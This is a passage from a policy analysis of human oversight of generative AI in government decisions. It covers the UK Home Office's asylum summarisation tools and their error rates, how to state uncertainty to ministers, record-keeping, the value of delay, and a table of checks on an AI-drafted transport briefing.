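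Switzerland's AI competence centre sets a more demanding standard, requiring officials to be able to justify, at any time, a decision based on a generative AI tool's results. A manager could test this by asking an official to defend a recommendation for ten minutes without notes. AlgorithmWatch considers the rule promising but wants more detail on how to follow it. It is also developing its own principles. One is that officials should treat every AI output as a draft that reflects choices they didn't make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. AlgorithmWatch argues that the friction this work creates is part of democracy.

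### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses human review on a large scale. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interviews with people seeking asylum, and its Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes both as built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. All asylum decision-makers had the search tool from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026.

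The ministry first tried both tools in small pilots in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. The quality of their decisions seemed unaffected. But the pilot couldn't show what would happen if caseworkers received inaccurate or incomplete summaries, because specialists had already removed those they judged faulty.

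Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that experts checked only a sample of summaries after the rollout. They looked at 203 between April and July, and 22% failed. They examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 failed. If the second stage was a recheck of doubtful cases, the better estimate may be 15%, which is those 30 as a share of the whole sample. Both 22% and 15% are above the pilot's 9%, but it is unclear what counted as a failure, so the standard may have changed. Nobody seems to have applied the same test to caseworkers' own notes, which would show whether the AI summaries were worse than what they replaced.

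Experts checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of the total if Open Rights Group's estimate of 70,000 cases is right. That estimate may be too high, since fewer than 50,000 people's cases were waiting for a first decision the previous November. If the true number was 20,000, experts checked 1%. Either way, a random sample of 203 with 22% failures puts the true failure rate between about 17% and 28%. But checking a sample doesn't stop faulty summaries outside it from reaching caseworkers, which the pilot's checks were meant to do.

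Caseworkers don't seem to have made up for this. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, counts seven error reports in four months. If even 15% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers had 3,000 to find. They may have spotted many of them without reporting them, but then the Home Office would know little about what its tool gets wrong. Illingworth also finds that a summary couldn't fail the experts' check just for leaving out key facts. If so, the published rates miss the most important kind of error in a summary.

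The government's main answer is that people still make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Norris also cited regular quality checks and a feedback inbox. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office responded to a later report by Open Rights Group by saying that trained specialists make the decisions, and that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results.

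Reading all the evidence would be a strong safeguard, but it conflicts with the tool's purpose of saving time. A summary can save a caseworker some time by helping them find their way around a 50-page transcript, but any further saving depends on them reading less of the evidence. Decision quality was also below target before the summaries were introduced. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the department's standard, against a target of 75%. Norris said in April that experts were still testing the search tool, but a successor confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

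Open Rights Group adds that the Home Office confirmed it hadn't followed the AI Playbook's principles for the tools, and cited their pilot status when explaining why. More detailed guidance wouldn't help a department that doesn't apply it. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office could also make errors easier to find while the tools are running. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Adding page references would let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in a minute.

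Asylum seekers are the people best placed to notice what a summary of their interview omits. They can correct the interview record, but nobody shows them the summary. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses a system and neglects whether the person being judged can question the result. Sending claimants the summary would take days and require translation, but it would still be cheaper than having a specialist reread every transcript. Rereading would take 72 minutes per transcript, three times as long as the tool saves.

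### Telling senior readers how sure to be

A minister who can't check a summary at least needs to know how far to trust it. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how analysts should present intelligence that AI had helped produce. It recommended putting the main judgement and its uncertainty first, with optional technical detail underneath. It also suggested training for senior readers and short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. The study predates the AI models that officials now use, but conveying uncertainty is still a problem. British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 75%, while a chatbot may use the word without any fixed probability in mind.

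The AI Playbook, which followed in February 2025, covers human control, security and staff skills, but none of its ten principles covers how to state uncertainty to a minister. Stating it as a numerical probability would help. In experiments with national security professionals, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2017 that people given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. By contrast, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a chatbot made people more confident in its answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

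The probability given to a minister should include doubt about the AI system itself. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that a new lorry sensor works safely. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the model has misunderstood the question, in which case they would put the chance that the sensor works safely at 50%. They should tell the minister 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and explain why it is lower than the model's estimate. This takes a few minutes, but the 20% is a guess until somebody records how often the model misunderstands questions.

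### Training and records

Short training can improve judgement. In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in probability made people's forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained forecasters. But the participants also received regular scores, which most officials don't. Claims that officials have been trained are also hard to verify. Open Rights Group says ministers and officials gave conflicting accounts of how the Home Office had trained caseworkers to use its AI tools.

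Software can record prompts automatically, so keeping records takes officials almost no time, but reading them takes longer. AlgorithmWatch points out that documentation may just create paperwork, and that a reviewer who looks at one official's work can't see that ten others got the same skewed answer. Somebody has to compare records across the department. An auditor who spent a day each month reviewing 20 decisions could find out whether officials keep asking for the best case for a policy and never for the case against. The records would not include what ministers ask on their personal accounts, and strict rules might push more of their use there.

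### Buying time by delaying a decision

Most of these checks are useless if the decision is due in ten minutes. Delay is valuable when someone will use it to look for errors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a brief contains a serious mistake, the mistake would cost £50 million, and a week of checking would catch it 40% of the time. Checking would save £1 million on average, so the minister should wait if the delay would cost less than that. Delaying a flood warning by a week would cost far more.

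Leaders can often delay part of a decision. A minister could allow driverless lorries on one motorway for three months and postpone the national licence, provided the trial can be reversed. Once a manufacturer has hired staff and opened depots, withdrawing permission becomes much harder. A delay can also become a decision by default, especially when a rival acts first or a legal deadline passes. Departments could agree in calmer times which kinds of decision always get an extra day of consideration, so that nobody has to argue for one during a crisis.

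### One briefing, with an hour or a week

Suppose the transport minister receives an AI-drafted paper recommending a national licence for driverless lorries. The times in this table are rough estimates. The first four checks fit in an hour because officials can do the second and third while a colleague prepares for the fourth.

| Check | Time | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| The minister privately notes a provisional view and what would change it | 5 minutes | Accepting the paper's answer without noticing |
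| An official puts the main question to the model in three framings | 15 minutes | Advice that depends on the wording |
| Another official traces the three most important figures to their sources | 30 minutes | Invented, misread or one-sided evidence |
| A colleague who has read the main safety study argues against the licence, and officials say how sure they are | 25 minutes | Weak reasoning and false confidence |
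| Someone who hasn't seen the paper writes two pages from the original reports | 3 days | Trade-offs that the paper left out |
| Analysts test the model on old licensing decisions with known results | 3 days | Errors the model makes repeatedly |
| Insurers, fire crews and drivers' unions comment on the draft | 5 days | Facts that nobody had written down |

The checks that fit in an hour mostly test the paper's claims. Finding what it omits usually takes days, because somebody has to go back to the evidence or to the people affected. If the minister has only an hour, it is probably best spent tracing the figures, since a wrong crash rate could reverse the decision and an official can often find the error without special expertise. The job losses missing from the paper would be harder to find that quickly, unless the minister thinks to ask who would be worse off.
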